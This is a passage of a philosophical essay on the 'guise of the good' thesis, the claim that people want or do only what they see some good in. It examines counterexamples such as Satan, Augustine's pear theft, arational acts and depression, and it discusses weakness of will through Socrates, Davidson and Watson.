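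Even if they are right about this, the man with the eggs may never have thought about what is good for human beings. Boyle and Lavin accept that knowing a truth doesn't mean knowing everything it presupposes. So they rely on the claim that he makes the explanation true by accepting a justification for what he is doing. But perhaps he only has to accept a plan in which mixing eggs is a step towards a cake. The real disagreement seems to be about whether someone can adopt a plan without seeing anything in its favour, and the facts about plants and cats don't settle that.

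### Belief, appearance or aim

Suppose a woman wants to swim in a cold lake. Philosophers who accept the guise of the good disagree about the sense in which the swim must seem good to her.

The woman may believe that there is something good about the swim, as in Raz's account of intention. Raz says that nobody needs the abstract concept of goodness for this. She only has to believe that the swim would have some particular quality, such as being refreshing, and treat this as a point in its favour. The account therefore need not demand too much of small children, who want things long before they have the concept of goodness.

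Tenenbaum holds that the swim only has to appear good to her, whatever she believes about it, just as the two equal lines of the Müller-Lyer illusion appear unequal even to someone who has measured them.

On a third version, goodness is the formal aim of her desire and needn't be part of what she thinks. This version is modelled on belief. If she believes that the lake is cold, she takes this to be true, but she doesn't also need to think "it is true that the lake is cold". If every belief required a further belief that it was true, she would need infinitely many beliefs to hold one. Truth is the standard her belief has to meet, and goodness is supposed to be the standard for desires in the same way. Tenenbaum combines this version with his own, and argues that children and animals can then have desires without being able to think about goodness.

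Boswell objects that removing goodness from the content of desire undermines the arguments from intelligibility. The swim makes sense to the woman because she has a particular good in mind, such as waking herself up. She can't learn the point of this desire from an aim that all desires share. Defenders might answer that she has waking up in mind and that goodness lies in how she regards it, but Boswell thinks she would still lack access to the good that is supposed to guide her. If he is right, Anscombe's and Quinn's arguments give the least support to the version that best suits small children.

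### Some good, or the most good

The thesis also has a weak and a strong version. The familiar weak version is that people see some good in whatever they want or do on purpose. The strong version is that they judge whatever they want most to be best.

Davidson defended a principle close to the strong claim. He held that if someone judges it better to do one thing than another, they want to do the first more. If the converse is also true, the strength of people's desires exactly matches their judgements of value. Davidson granted that people can, it seems obvious, think one thing better and want another more, and he had to explain how they can act against their better judgement. But he thought the principle was true on a natural reading.

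Tenenbaum suggests an argument on Davidson's behalf. If the woman judges that swimming would be better than answering her letters, this is normally enough to explain why she swims, and we don't need to add that she has a strong desire to swim. But he thinks this shows at most that people have some motivation to do what they judge to be good overall. They might still have a stronger desire to do something else.

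None of the other arguments supports the strong claim either. The cook who adds sage sees something desirable in a better-tasting stew, but he may think he ought not to be cooking at all. If the woman sees some good in both swimming and answering her letters, the weak claim is true whichever she does, so it can't explain why she chose one over the other.

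## People who seem to want what they think is bad

The weak claim, that people see some good in whatever they want or do on purpose, is hard to refute with examples. A smoker who thinks she ought to stop may still see some good in smoking. The philosopher Gary Watson describes a squash player who has an urge to hit his opponent with his racket but sees no value in doing it. Tenenbaum can reply that, whatever the player believes, hitting his opponent looks good to him for a moment.

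To refute the claim that people act only for what seems good to them, a critic needs somebody who wants a thing because it is bad, or who does something on purpose without seeing any good in it. Critics also describe people who see plenty of good in something and don't want it, but these people would refute the converse claim, that seeing good in a thing makes people want it.

### Satan and the pears

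In John Milton's *Paradise Lost* (1667), Satan has lost his war against God. He says goodbye to hope and remorse and declares, "Evil, be thou my good." He seems to resolve to pursue evil as others pursue good.

Anscombe discussed this line in *Intention* and did not think it had to be nonsense. If Satan says that the good of a thing is that it's bad, we can ask him what is good about its being bad. He might answer that goodness is impotent, slavish and inglorious. The good he sees in evil is then "my intact liberty in the unsubmissiveness of my will". People do value liberty, and Anscombe thinks the questions must end with something people value.

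Velleman complained that if people always act for what seems good to them, we get "a rather sappy Satan", who still loves the good at heart. Some defenders of this view would welcome that result. *A Modest Defense of the Guise of the Good* criticises the idea that evil people are interesting and powerful because they are devoted to evil itself.

Anscombe seems to have found a good that Milton's Satan really does seek. In the next lines, Satan says that evil will at least let him share an empire with the king of heaven, and he has already said that it is better to reign in hell than to serve in heaven. A reader with no theory of desire could see that he wants power and hates to submit. Velleman may be right that a more thorough devil is possible, but Milton's Satan isn't an example of one.

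Augustine is a harder case, because he was reporting his own behaviour. In his *Confessions*, he recalls that one night, when he was sixteen, he and some friends stripped a neighbour's pear tree. The pears were not tempting, and the boys barely tasted them before throwing them to the hogs. Augustine says he was "seeking no profit from wickedness but only to be wicked", in the translation Orsi quotes in *Perverse Reasons*.

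Augustine was not satisfied with this explanation. He observed that nobody commits murder without a motive, and looked for his own. He suggested that he had been imitating God by acting as if no law applied to him. He also said that he would never have done it alone, so he must have loved the company. Since Aquinas, most scholars have thought that Augustine found some apparent good behind the theft. But Schmid, in *The Guise of the Bad in Augustine's Pear Theft*, points out that Augustine's two explanations seem to exclude each other. Stealing to show that he answered to nobody does seem hard to reconcile with stealing because his friends were going.

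Augustine's suggestion that he stole in imitation of God looks like an attempt to save the view that people always act for an apparent good. He was a bishop in his forties when he wrote about the theft, and he was sure that there had to be a motive. His other explanation, that he stole because of the company he was in, is better because it implies something that could be false, namely that he would have stayed at home if the others had. It is harder to say what he would have done differently if he hadn't been imitating God.

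### A defence of wanting the bad

Orsi takes Augustine's first description at face value. He assumes that people can find badness itself attractive, and asks whether anyone who does must be confused. This excludes a sadist who spreads frightening news because it causes pain but never considers whether causing pain is bad.

Such a person seems to contradict himself:

1. To say that stealing is wrong is to say that there is reason not to steal.
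2. Augustine treats the fact that stealing is wrong as a reason to steal.
3. So he treats the very thing that counts against stealing as counting in favour of it.

Orsi answers that "there is a reason not to steal" differs from "I have a reason not to steal". Augustine can accept the first without caring about it, and believe that the wrongness gives him a reason to go ahead. Philosophers disagree about whether people have reasons that don't depend on their own motives, as in Williams's example of the man who doesn't care about his health, so Augustine need not be misusing the word "reason". Orsi thinks Augustine's fault is in how he relates to other people. He refuses to be accountable to the owner of the pears, and the only justification he could honestly offer is that taking them was wrong.

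I think Orsi shows that such a boy could be consistent, but this doesn't yet refute the guise of the good. If Augustine believes he has a reason to steal, he still acts on what he sees as a reason, which is all Scanlon's version requires. He is a counterexample to the traditional version only if he can believe he has a reason to steal without thinking there is anything good about stealing. Raz holds that reasons are facts that show some value in an action, so he would deny that this is possible, and the example won't persuade anyone who shares his view of reasons.

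In *The Guise of the Bad*, Raz (2016) distinguishes two things the title might mean. A man may humiliate a colleague because the cruelty moves him, without treating the cruelty as a reason. Raz accepts that people act from bad motives like this, but he is puzzled about whether anyone can take the badness of an act as a reason for doing it. He thinks that most people who say they do have some other reason. Perhaps they enjoy hurting whoever the act is bad for, or they want to shock people who disapprove of it.

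The difficult case is somebody who has thought about what reasons are and wants to defy the concept. Raz calls this person a Luciferian, and compares the ambition to wanting to add one to one without getting two. The Luciferian can't turn badness into a reason, but he might act on the belief that he has. Raz offers two ways to understand him:

- He really does believe, irrationally, that his choice has made badness a reason. Then the guise of the good has an exception.
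- He is deceiving himself. His urge to defy is what moves him, and the belief only lets him feel that he has succeeded. Then the thesis survives.

The second reading creates a problem for Raz's thesis that people act *because* they believe there is some good in what they do. A self-deceived person has this belief but doesn't act because of it. Raz sees the same difficulty in someone who wants revenge for an accident and so persuades himself that the other person caused it deliberately. He says it matters little whether the thesis covers such people. But if it does, "because" has a much weaker meaning, and this was the part of the thesis that explained their actions.

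Tenenbaum (2018), in *The Guise of the Guise of the Bad*, thinks the main replies to such cases either undermine the reasons for holding the thesis or misdescribe perverse motives. His own reply treats goodness as the aim of desire and compares perverse motives with perverse beliefs. Suppose a man believes a rumour because every sensible person rejects it. He thinks it is badly supported, but in believing it he still takes it to be true. Similarly, Satan might think of an act only as evil and still, in wanting it, hold it to be good.

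This is probably the best reply to the purest cases, but we learn less about Satan from it than from Anscombe's. We can guess what else he will do if he wants liberty, but not if he sees good in evil only in the sense that he wants it.

### Acting for no good at all

In 1991, Rosalind Hursthouse drew attention to acts she called arational, which people do intentionally but not for a reason, and would not do without the emotion that grips them. These acts are neither wicked nor strange: a father ruffles his daughter's hair out of affection, a driver kicks a car that has broken down, a woman tears up a photograph of a rival she hates.

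The woman who tears up the photograph may want to hurt her rival, but she doesn't believe that tearing a piece of paper will do it. We can say that she just wants to tear up the photograph, but then we haven't said what good she sees in tearing it.

A defender could look for a further purpose, such as relieving tension, and people do sometimes kick things for that reason. But the father isn't trying to get rid of his affection, and he needn't be trying to reassure his daughter. He ruffles her hair because he loves her, and adding a purpose seems to get the explanation wrong. *Voodoo dolls and angry lions* (2015) goes further, arguing that a belief paired with a desire is neither necessary nor sufficient to cause an emotional act such as kicking a door.

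A more promising view is that the good lies in expressing the emotion. Someone who tears her clothes in grief may feel that carrying on as usual would be false to what has happened. She sees her act as doing justice to the loss, even though it achieves nothing. This view fits grief well, and perhaps the father too. It is less convincing for the driver, who may not care about expressing his anger fittingly. The defender can still say that the kick looked good to the driver at the time, but the only evidence may be that he kicked the car.

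Raz's restriction to independent intentions, which a person can have before acting on them, would exclude the father's case, but not that of a woman who spends an hour driving home to tear up the photograph. Perhaps by the time she arrives she has thought of something good about tearing it up. But if anger alone can make her tear up a photograph on her desk, I don't see why it couldn't also keep her driving for an hour.

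Idle gestures are less of a problem. Velleman teased his colleagues that the agent in much philosophy of action is "a square", who does nothing intentionally unless it seems desirable. Raz replied that squares make idle gestures too, and added that the thesis fits Hitler and religious fanatics more straightforwardly than the neighbourhood grocer. Leaving out idle gestures makes the thesis somewhat less general, but an observer loses very little, because they wouldn't expect to learn much about a person's values from how that person strokes their hair.

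### Seeing the good and staying in bed

Michael Stocker's *Desiring the Bad* (1979) is about people who have lost interest in things they still think are good. He wrote about depression, despair, and accidie, an old word for spiritual weariness. A depressed woman may know that seeing her friends would do her good, and yet have no desire to see them. Stocker thought that seeing the good but lacking the will to pursue it was often part of what is wrong in such a state.

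The guise of the good implies that a person sees some good in whatever she wants, but not that she wants everything she sees some good in. Similarly, someone who buys a theatre ticket and stays at home doesn't break the rule that everyone in the theatre must have a ticket. To threaten the thesis, a critic would have to describe a person who wants something she sees no good in. If she hurt herself because it was bad for her, her case would be like Augustine's.

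The depressed woman is a problem for philosophers who also accept the converse, that judging something good motivates people to pursue it. Their best reply is that such a judgement normally motivates, but depression interferes. Tenenbaum warns that they have to explain the interference without undermining their account of ordinary action. They want to say that a healthy woman's judgement is enough to explain why she visits her friends. But the depressed woman makes the same judgement and stays in bed, so a critic will say that the healthy woman must have had a desire as well.

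They could say instead that the visit no longer *looks* good to the depressed woman, although she believes it is good. This sounds true to life, but "looks good" now means little more than "attracts her".

Depression may be a bigger problem for theories that, like Hobbes's, explain the good in terms of desire. In *Depression and the Problem of Absent Desires*, Tully uses depression to challenge the theory that what is good for people is getting what they desire. Someone so depressed that she wants nothing has no unsatisfied desires, but her life is clearly going badly.

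Stocker's cases should also make an observer cautious. Someone who watched this woman stay in bed for a week could easily conclude that she doesn't value her friends. The guise of the good doesn't support that inference, because it links only what people do, not what they leave undone, to what they see as good.

### How many exceptions?

Tenenbaum thinks that trading examples leads to stalemate. Defenders of the thesis cite desires that seem to make no sense unless their objects look good, and critics cite people whose motives don't seem to match their values. Some defenders now apply the thesis only to normal cases.

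Raz is wary of casually allowing exceptions to the guise of the good, because he denies that it is an ordinary generalisation like "birds fly". The thesis is supposed to explain what makes human actions intentional, so if it is true, an act done for its badness should be incomprehensible, not just rare.

Raz allows for marginal cases. Perry Smith, one of the murderers in Truman Capote's *In Cold Blood* (1966), said he thought his victim was a very nice gentleman "right up to the moment I cut his throat", and that he didn't realise what he had done until he heard the sound. Raz suggests that Smith may have acted intentionally but with limited control over what he was doing. He thinks all psychological theses have marginal cases like this and don't need to be revised each time we find one.

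This seems reasonable for Smith, because we can tell that something was wrong with his control without asking whether he saw any good in the killing. But Augustine knew he was stealing pears, and the only odd thing about him is that he seems to have seen no good in it. If that were enough to make a case marginal, no case could count against the thesis.

In *Exceptional Exercises of Constitutive Capacities*, Fix (2026) bases his reading of the thesis on the nature of our capacity to act. He argues that this can explain both how the supposed counterexamples are possible and why they are odd. For example, a fluent speaker who loses track of a long sentence and ends it with the wrong verb is still exercising her ability to speak English, and we need the idea of that ability to understand what went wrong. In *The Error Condition*, Fix similarly treats error as an imperfection of an action. On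 this approach, Augustine would still be exercising a capacity to act for the good, but in an exceptional way.

This view has the advantage that it doesn't require a hidden motive for Augustine, and it fits our sense that there is something odd about him and Satan. It fits the father less well, because nobody thinks it odd to ruffle a child's hair, and nothing seems to have gone wrong when he does it. A defender could say that an act can be exceptional without being a failure, but would then have to explain what makes an act exceptional, since ruffling a child's hair is also very common.

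Suppose an observer sees a man tear up a photograph. If the guise of the good has no exceptions, she can conclude that he saw some good in tearing it up as long as she knows he did it on purpose. If it has exceptions, she also needs some reason to think that this isn't one of them. She could find out whether he was furious, whether he had planned it, and whether he can say why he did it.

She can't get a probability from the thesis if it only describes a human capacity. "Adult humans have 32 teeth" is a true description of the species but a poor guide to how many teeth a particular adult has, because many people have lost some. To know how likely it is that this man saw any good in tearing up the photograph, she would need to know how often people in his situation act without seeing any. I suspect people rarely do this when an act takes planning and effort, such as training to be a nurse,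 and do it much more often when they kick a door.

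## Arguments that desire does not aim at the good

Most people who kick doors or steal pears would admit that they were behaving oddly, but David Velleman and Kieran Setiya think the guise of the good is also wrong about ordinary actions, such as looking at a watch.

### Wanting to know the time

In *The Guise of the Good*, Velleman describes a person who looks at his watch because he wants to know the time. Davidson would treat both this desire and the cook's desire for a better stew as something like value judgements.

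Velleman first raises the familiar objection that small children have desires but lack the concept of goodness. He adds that adults have to teach them the concept, and it is hard to see how they could do so except by correcting desires the children already have.

A defender can fall back on the version of the thesis that makes goodness the formal aim of desire, so that "good" describes only how the child regards what she wants. Velleman explains this version using the notion of direction of fit, which philosophers usually trace to Anscombe. If an inventory doesn't match what is on the shelves, somebody should correct the inventory, but if a shopping list doesn't match, somebody should go shopping. Beliefs are like inventories and desires are like shopping lists. A man who believes that the door is shut regards this as true, while a man who wants the door shut regards it as something to bring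 about. The defender adds that to regard something as to be brought about is to regard it as good.

Velleman doesn't mind this use of "good", but denies that it gives us a judgement of value:

1. A woman who imagines that she has won the lottery regards this as true, though only in imagination. So imagining has the same direction of fit as believing.
2. But she doesn't judge that she has won, and her fantasy gives her no reason to conclude that she can afford a house.
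3. A belief is a judgement because people, or their minds, regulate beliefs so as to track the truth. They take up a belief when the evidence supports it and drop it when the evidence turns. They regulate fantasies by what is exciting or consoling.
4. So a desire would be a judgement of value only if people regulated their desires so as to track what is really worth bringing about.
5. What distinguishes desiring from wishing and hoping is something else. People can wish for the impossible, and can hope for what already seems to be the case, but they can desire only what seems attainable.

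Velleman concludes that desire aims at the attainable, not the good. In his view, wanting something doesn't involve judging it good, just as imagining something doesn't involve judging it true.

Velleman's claim that desire aims at the attainable is open to question. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009) mentions people who seem to desire that they had never been born, or that pi were a rational number. Velleman can call these wishes rather than desires, and perhaps they are. A bigger problem is that desire could aim at both the attainable and the good. Velleman replies that only someone already committed to treating desires as judgements would be tempted to add the second aim. But Anscombe and Quinn gave separate arguments for linking desire to the good, so his reply works only if those arguments also fail.

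His better evidence comes from what people are able to want. Nobody can believe "I am five inches taller than I really am", because anyone who understands the sentence can see that it is false. But people seem able to want something while thinking of it as worthless. If desire aimed at the good as belief aims at the truth, this should be impossible too.

Tenenbaum's view that desires are appearances allows for this, since a worthless act can look good to someone who knows better. In a handbook chapter also called *The Guise of the Good*, he argues that intentions, not desires, are the counterpart of beliefs. This is a good answer to Velleman, who considers only whether desires are like beliefs or like fantasies. An appearance isn't a judgement, but unlike a fantasy it gives us some reason to believe what it shows, unless we learn otherwise. The defender still has to explain why a craving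 for a cigarette should count as evidence that smoking is good.

If Tenenbaum is right, we should look for the aim at the good in what people decide to do. Velleman thinks it is missing there too. He imagines being in such despair that he smashes crockery. He does it because it seems utterly worthless, and that makes sense to him in his mood. He isn't trying to feel better, because that strikes him as absurd. Velleman concludes that a reason has to make sense of an act but needn't show any good in it. A defender will suspect that "it makes sense to smash the plates" only means there is something to be said for smashing them. Whether this suspicion is fair depends on how much the word "good" means in the thesis.

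### Knowing that a reason is a bad one

Setiya's argument doesn't depend on moods like this. He accepts Anscombe's view that a person who acts intentionally can say why. Suppose that John is doing something because of some fact, and that this fact is no reason to do it. Both can be true, since everyone agrees that people often act for bad reasons. It seems that John could also know both. If he did, he would be acting intentionally, and could say why, without thinking there was anything to be said for what he was doing.

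Wright (2020), in *No Sympathy for the Devil*, repeats Setiya's example of a man who runs out of a burning house. Somebody points out that his family is still inside, so the fire is a reason to go upstairs and rescue them. The man agrees, and says that the danger is no reason for him to flee but is the reason for which he is fleeing.

This example isn't very convincing, though the argument doesn't depend on it. A man who runs from a fire surely sees some good in not burning. He would more naturally say that the danger was a reason to run, but a much weaker one than his family's need for help.

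Tenenbaum replies with a puzzle named after the philosopher G. E. Moore. "It is raining and I don't believe that it is raining" could be true of me, and other people could know that it was, but I can't sensibly believe it myself. So two facts about John can be compatible even if John can't accept both of them while he acts.

The reply shows that Setiya's conclusion doesn't follow from his premises, but not that the conclusion is false. Moore's sentence is faulty because to believe something is to take it to be true. To explain a similar fault in John, we would have to say that to act is to take the act to be good, which Setiya denies. People also say things like "I'm only going because he told me not to, and I know that's no reason", which sounds foolish but is much easier to understand than Moore's sentence.

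Wright argues from what the man would have thought if he had stopped to deliberate. The man is running because of the danger, so he would have treated the danger as relevant to whether to run. Treating something as relevant in deliberation means counting it for or against a course of action, so he would have seen the danger as a reason in the sense that Setiya says the man can do without. This may be right, but the man didn't deliberate. The guise of the good is a claim about what people see in their acts when they act, so Wright still needs to show that the man saw the danger as a reason while he was running.

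Another reply starts from how John knows why he is acting. If Dave, the man who knelt in front of a car, learned his motive from a therapist, he could say why he had knelt, but the motive still wouldn't have been his reason. So Setiya can't identify a person's reason just by what they believe when they answer the question "Why?", because it also matters where the belief comes from. On this view, people who act for a reason know what they are doing partly because they are disposed to judge that there is reason to do it, even if they haven't made that judgement. This seems the most promising reply to Setiya, though he could still ask why the knowledge has to come from a judgement about what is worth doing rather than simply from having decided.

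### What "good" could mean

Velleman and Peter Railton argue that the thesis faces a dilemma, which Tenenbaum sets out. If "good" means something definite, such as pleasure, then the thesis is that everyone who acts on purpose is after pleasure, which is false. If "good" just means whatever people aim at, then the thesis is trivially true, as Hobbes's version is.

Philip Clark thinks there is a middle position, in which everyone who reasons about what to do might be aiming at a good life without agreeing on what a good life contains. "A good life" doesn't just mean whatever people aim at, since we can ask whether a dead friend had a good life without trying to decide what to do.

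Tenenbaum argues that even a purely formal idea of the good can constrain how people reason. The comparison with truth makes this plausible. The claim that belief aims at truth contains no information about the weather, but it explains what is wrong with believing both that it is raining and that it isn't. It is harder to find a constraint on action that only the good can explain. It seems irrational to intend to spend tonight in Paris and also intend to spend it in Rome. But according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009), Michael Bratman explains such demands for consistency by how people use intentions to plan, and his explanation doesn't require them to see their plans as good.

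Setiya has also objected that merely seeing an act as good doesn't make it intelligible. Boswell can answer this because he requires the person to see some particular good in it. His requirement also gives the thesis some content, as long as the list of particular goods is limited. If its defenders add to the list whenever somebody does something strange, the thesis becomes trivial again.

### Williams's extra step

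In *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy* (1985), Bernard Williams criticised a Kantian argument that starts from the guise of the good. According to the argument, rational agents want various outcomes, so they must think these outcomes good. They need freedom to bring them about, so they must think their own freedom good too. Kantians then hope to show that everyone must respect everyone else's freedom. Williams rejected the first inference because he thought that wanting an outcome does not by itself amount to thinking it good. Orsi finds three arguments for this claim in a single paragraph of the book.

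One argument is about personal ends. Calling something good suggests that other people could recognise it as good, but a man can want his football team to win without thinking that anyone else should see good in it. Someone might reply that he thinks only that a win would be good for him. The argument from immediate ends is that people can want things without thinking even this, because "good for me" refers to a person's longer-term interests, and somebody who suddenly wants a biscuit needn't be thinking about those.

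Orsi considers whether the person might see a special kind of good in the biscuit, one that holds only here and now, but objects that philosophers would be inventing this kind of good to save the theory. Saying that the good in eating the biscuit is that the person finds it good doesn't help either, since we can then ask what they find good about it. But "it would taste nice" is an ordinary answer, and pleasantness was already on Anscombe's list. Orsi thinks that anyone who sees a pleasure as good for them must see it as making their life at least a little better, but this seems too strong a requirement for someone reaching for a biscuit.

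The third argument is more troublesome. Suppose a woman finds all the value in her life in a spiritual vocation that requires celibacy, but still wants sex. This description seems to make sense. But if she sees some good in whatever she wants, then she sees some good in sex, so she doesn't find all the value in her vocation.

A defender can say that sex appears good to the woman although she judges that it isn't. Orsi replies that she would then have two conflicting evaluations, whereas the woman we described values only one thing and has a desire that gets in its way. This reply depends mostly on what "value" means. If it means what she endorses on reflection, the defender's answer seems good enough, because it is natural to say that sex tempts her by looking good. Orsi admits that the argument isn't conclusive. He suggests a looser thesis, on which people must see good in some of what they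 want but not in all of it. The woman would easily fit this thesis, but an observer could no longer apply it to a particular act.

### Other things an action might show

Suppose a woman gets up at five every morning to run in the rain. If the guise of the good thesis is true, we can infer that she sees some good in doing it. Rival theories would support different inferences.

Velleman has proposed that action aims at conscious control of one's own behaviour. Someone who catches a falling glass because they have decided to, rather than by reflex, acts partly from an inclination to do what they accept they are going to do. He has also described the aim as self-understanding, meaning roughly that people do what makes sense to them. If he is right, we can infer that running at five fits the woman's idea of herself and of what she does in the mornings, though she may have stopped seeing any good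 in it years ago. This seems true of many habits.

Clark objects that Velleman's view makes it hard to see why we criticise people who act for bad reasons, since they are just as much in control of what they do as people who act for good ones. In his handbook chapter, Tenenbaum raises a similar worry about self-understanding. If self-understanding is the standard for all action, an act that gives me less of it must fall short in some way, but it isn't clear why I shouldn't give up a little of it for a lot of money.

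Setiya denies that action must aim at the good. He favours the view that somebody who acts for a reason knows an explanation of what they are doing. On this view, we could infer from the woman's running that she can tell us why she runs. But we would have to ask her to learn the reason, and her answer needn't mention anything she thinks good.

Other philosophers keep the form of the old thesis but replace the good with reasons. According to the guise of reasons, as Gregory states it, we only desire to act in ways we believe we have normative reason to act in. Scanlon likewise holds that the desires that move us are judgements about what we have reason to do. From the woman's running we could infer that she sees something as counting in favour of it, such as a promise to run with a friend. An observer who concluded that she valued running might sign her up for a marathon, even though she would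 be glad if the friend cancelled. *Acting and Believing Under the Guise of Normative Reasons* uses the same idea to explain what people believe as well as what they do.

But Williams's objection may also apply to the guise of reasons. Orsi points out that people who take themselves to have a reason usually expect others to recognise it. Even opponents in a tennis match can see that each has a reason to win. People who take themselves to have a reason also seem committed to thinking that anybody in exactly the same position would have the same reason. A man who just wants his team to win may neither expect others to recognise a reason for this nor think that anybody in his position would have one.

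The simplest rival view is that a desire is a disposition to act. This is the most widely held theory of desire, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, and *Reconsidering Some Dogmas about Desires* (Lauria and Deonna, 2017) calls it the main dogma about desire. A crude version would imply that a woman with a stutter desires to stutter, since she is disposed to do it. So defenders usually say that to desire something is to be disposed to do whatever one believes is likely to bring it about. Even this definition may count too many dispositions as desires. A nervous tennis player who believes that serving a certain way will produce a double fault may find herself serving that way without wanting to double-fault.

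On this theory, the woman's running shows that she wants something she believes running will bring about, perhaps fitness or an hour away from her family. It doesn't show that she sees any good in that thing, or any reason for it. Her behaviour may not show how strong her desire is either. On this view a stronger desire is one with more power over what she does, but as the encyclopedia points out, this power can vary with mood and tiredness when the person doesn't seem to want the thing any more or less. A father is less disposed to do things for his daughter when he is half asleep, though he cares about her just as much. Likewise, if the woman stays in bed one morning, she may simply have slept badly.

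## Weakness of will: when wanting and valuing part

Suppose the runner has slept well. The alarm goes off at five, and she thinks it would be better to get up and run, but she stays in bed. Nothing is stopping her and she hasn't changed her mind. Philosophers call this weakness of will, or akrasia, which means intentionally doing one thing while judging that another would be better.

The weak version of the guise of the good is consistent with her staying in bed instead of exercising, because she can see some good in a warm bed. The strong version, that people want most whatever they judge best, seems false of her. Observers need something like the strong version to rank a person's values rather than just list them. If they watched her stay in bed every morning for a week, they would conclude that she values sleep above fitness, but she would say that she values fitness more.

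An action is akratic only if it conflicts with the person's overall judgement. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Weakness of Will* (2008) describes Jimmy, who chooses chocolate mousse over dry Wheaties that he judges to be healthier. He isn't akratic if he thinks the mousse is the better dessert all things considered.

### Overcome by pleasure

In Plato's *Protagoras* (translated by W. R. M. Lamb, 1924), Socrates says that most people think of knowledge as a slave that passion, love or fear can drag about. They say a man may know what is best but do something else because pleasure overcomes him. Socrates thinks this explanation is absurd.

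Socrates first asks what is bad about the pleasures that overcome people. Most people would answer that these pleasures lead to disease and poverty, which are painful. Surgery and military service are painful too, but people call them good because of the pleasure or relief that follows. He concludes that most people have no standard of good and bad except pleasure and pain in the long run.

If so, "good" and "pleasant" are two names for the same thing, and we can replace one with the other. Then the man who knowingly did something bad because pleasure overcame him did it because *the good* overcame him. This good must have been smaller than the evil that came with it, or he would have done nothing wrong. So he took a greater evil in exchange for a lesser good.

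Socrates thinks nobody would knowingly make that exchange, so the man must have misjudged the sizes. Pleasures, like physical objects, look larger when they are near. The man needed an art of measurement to correct for distance. Plato has Socrates conclude that being overcome by pleasure is really ignorance.

The argument works best if there is only one kind of good to measure. If the runner were choosing between one pleasant hour now and two later, taking the one would look like a miscalculation. But she may be comparing warmth with fitness, or with a promise to a friend. It is less absurd to say that one kind of good attracted her more than another she judged to be greater.

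The argument has a gap even with a single scale. Socrates says that the smaller pleasure is "unworthy to conquer", but it might conquer anyway, as a worse team sometimes wins. He assumes that a pleasure attracts people only as much as they think it is worth. This is the strong version of the guise of the good, so he can't use it to show that akrasia is impossible.

He may still be right about distance. Someone who knows that a far-off tower is taller than a nearby house can still see it as smaller. The bed might look better to the runner in the same way, even though she knows it isn't. We would then have to explain why she acts on the appearance rather than on what she knows.

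The twentieth-century philosopher R. M. Hare reached a conclusion close to Socrates's by a different argument. He held that someone who sincerely thinks "I ought to get up" accepts the command "Let me get up", and that anyone who sincerely accepts a command to themselves obeys it if they can. So if the runner stays in bed, either she can't get up or she doesn't really think she ought to. If she says she ought to, she may only mean that other people would say so. Hare thought the surest way to learn a person's moral principles was to study what they did.

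This would be convenient for observers, but it doesn't fit ordinary experience. J. L. Austin wrote that we "often succumb to temptation with calm and even with finesse." He described a dinner at which the ice cream came in segments, one for each guest, and he took two without snatching them or losing control.

### Davidson's three principles

Davidson was certain that akrasia happens. He also found two principles about action very plausible, and the three claims seem to be inconsistent:

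1. If someone wants to do one thing more than another, and believes she is free to do either, she will do the first if she does either intentionally.
2. If someone judges that it would be better to do one thing than another, she wants to do the first more.
3. There are akratic actions.

The runner judges that running would be better than staying in bed. The second principle implies that she wants to run more than she wants to stay in bed. The first implies that she will then run if she does either on purpose, but she stays in bed on purpose.

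Davidson kept all three claims by distinguishing conditional from unconditional judgements. "In the light of everything I have considered, running is better" is conditional, because it is a judgement about what a body of reasons supports. "Running is better" is unconditional. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares the conditional judgement to Hercule Poirot's thought that the evidence so far points to Colonel Mustard, which Poirot can have without concluding that Mustard is guilty.

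According to Davidson, the runner makes the conditional judgement but never draws the unconditional conclusion. The second principle applies only to unconditional judgements, so it doesn't imply that she wants to run more than she wants to stay in bed. She doesn't contradict herself, but she is irrational, because she breaks Davidson's principle of continence, which requires people to do what they judge best on the basis of all the available relevant reasons. She has a reason to stay in bed, but in her own judgement it isn't a sufficient reason to stay there rather than run.

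Tenenbaum, in *Akrasia and Irrationality*, adds that on Davidson's account the akratic person also accepts an unconditional judgement in favour of what she does. Observers can therefore infer from the runner's behaviour that she judges staying in bed to be better, as the strong version implies. But they probably wanted to know which option she judges better in the light of all her reasons, and her behaviour misleads them about that.

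Many philosophers think Davidson still leaves out some real cases. Michael Bratman describes Sam, who is depressed and has drunk much of a bottle of wine, although he has to be up early with a clear head. When a friend asks how he can think it best to drink, Sam replies that he thinks it would be best to abstain, but he is drinking anyway. Davidson has to say that Sam hasn't drawn the unconditional conclusion, but Sam seems to have drawn it and said so.

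If we believe Sam, the second principle does not always hold. Alfred Mele holds that how strongly a person wants something can differ from how highly they value it. For example, a reward's closeness may make us want it more than we think it is worth. This view keeps Socrates's point about distance but drops his claim that the person must be ignorant.

It is hard to know how far to loosen the connection between judgement and action. If there were no special connection, choosing a worse option would be no more puzzling than picking up a stone that isn't the roundest nearby, as Hare pointed out. And if a woman's desire conflicts so strongly with her judgement that she is horrified by what she is doing, we may doubt that she is acting freely.

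Defenders of the guise of the good have a similar difficulty. Baker argues that the versions Raz and Tenenbaum defend are either too strong to allow weakness of will or too weak to show, as they intend, that practical and theoretical reason are fundamentally the same. *Akratic Action under the Guise of the Good* (2020) tries to accommodate akrasia by appealing to conflicting beliefs. The runner might believe both that she ought to get up and that she ought to stay where she is. If so, observers could learn about only one of these beliefs from her behaviour.

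### What a person most wants

*Free Agency* (Watson, 1975) describes a squash player who wants to smash his opponent's face with the racket. Watson uses the example to show that "what I most want" is ambiguous. It can mean what I desire most strongly, measured by what I end up doing, or what I value most.

Watson describes two ways in which wanting and valuing can differ. In the first, a person desires something without valuing it at all, as the squash player does. Watson compares two men who give up sex. One thinks celibacy is the more fulfilling life but admits that he is losing something. The other thinks his sexual desires are the work of the devil, so he believes he loses nothing.

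Second, a person may value something but desire it more strongly than she thinks its value justifies. This is the runner's situation. Watson thinks it is the safer example, because even the man with the devil might have to admit that sex would be pleasant. It is also enough to refute the strong version of the guise of the good.

Watson adds that valuing and desiring differ in why people want something, not in what they want. Someone may want to eat because she is hungry, because she enjoys eating, or because she thinks she needs the nourishment. To tell whether a desire comes from her values, we have to know why she has it, and watching her eat may not be enough.

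Heathwood (2019), in *Which Desires Are Relevant to Well-Being?*, draws a different distinction, between two senses of wanting. In the merely behavioural sense, to want something is to be disposed to try to get it. In the other sense, a person wants something when it genuinely attracts her, so that she is enthusiastic about it or looks forward to it with pleasure.

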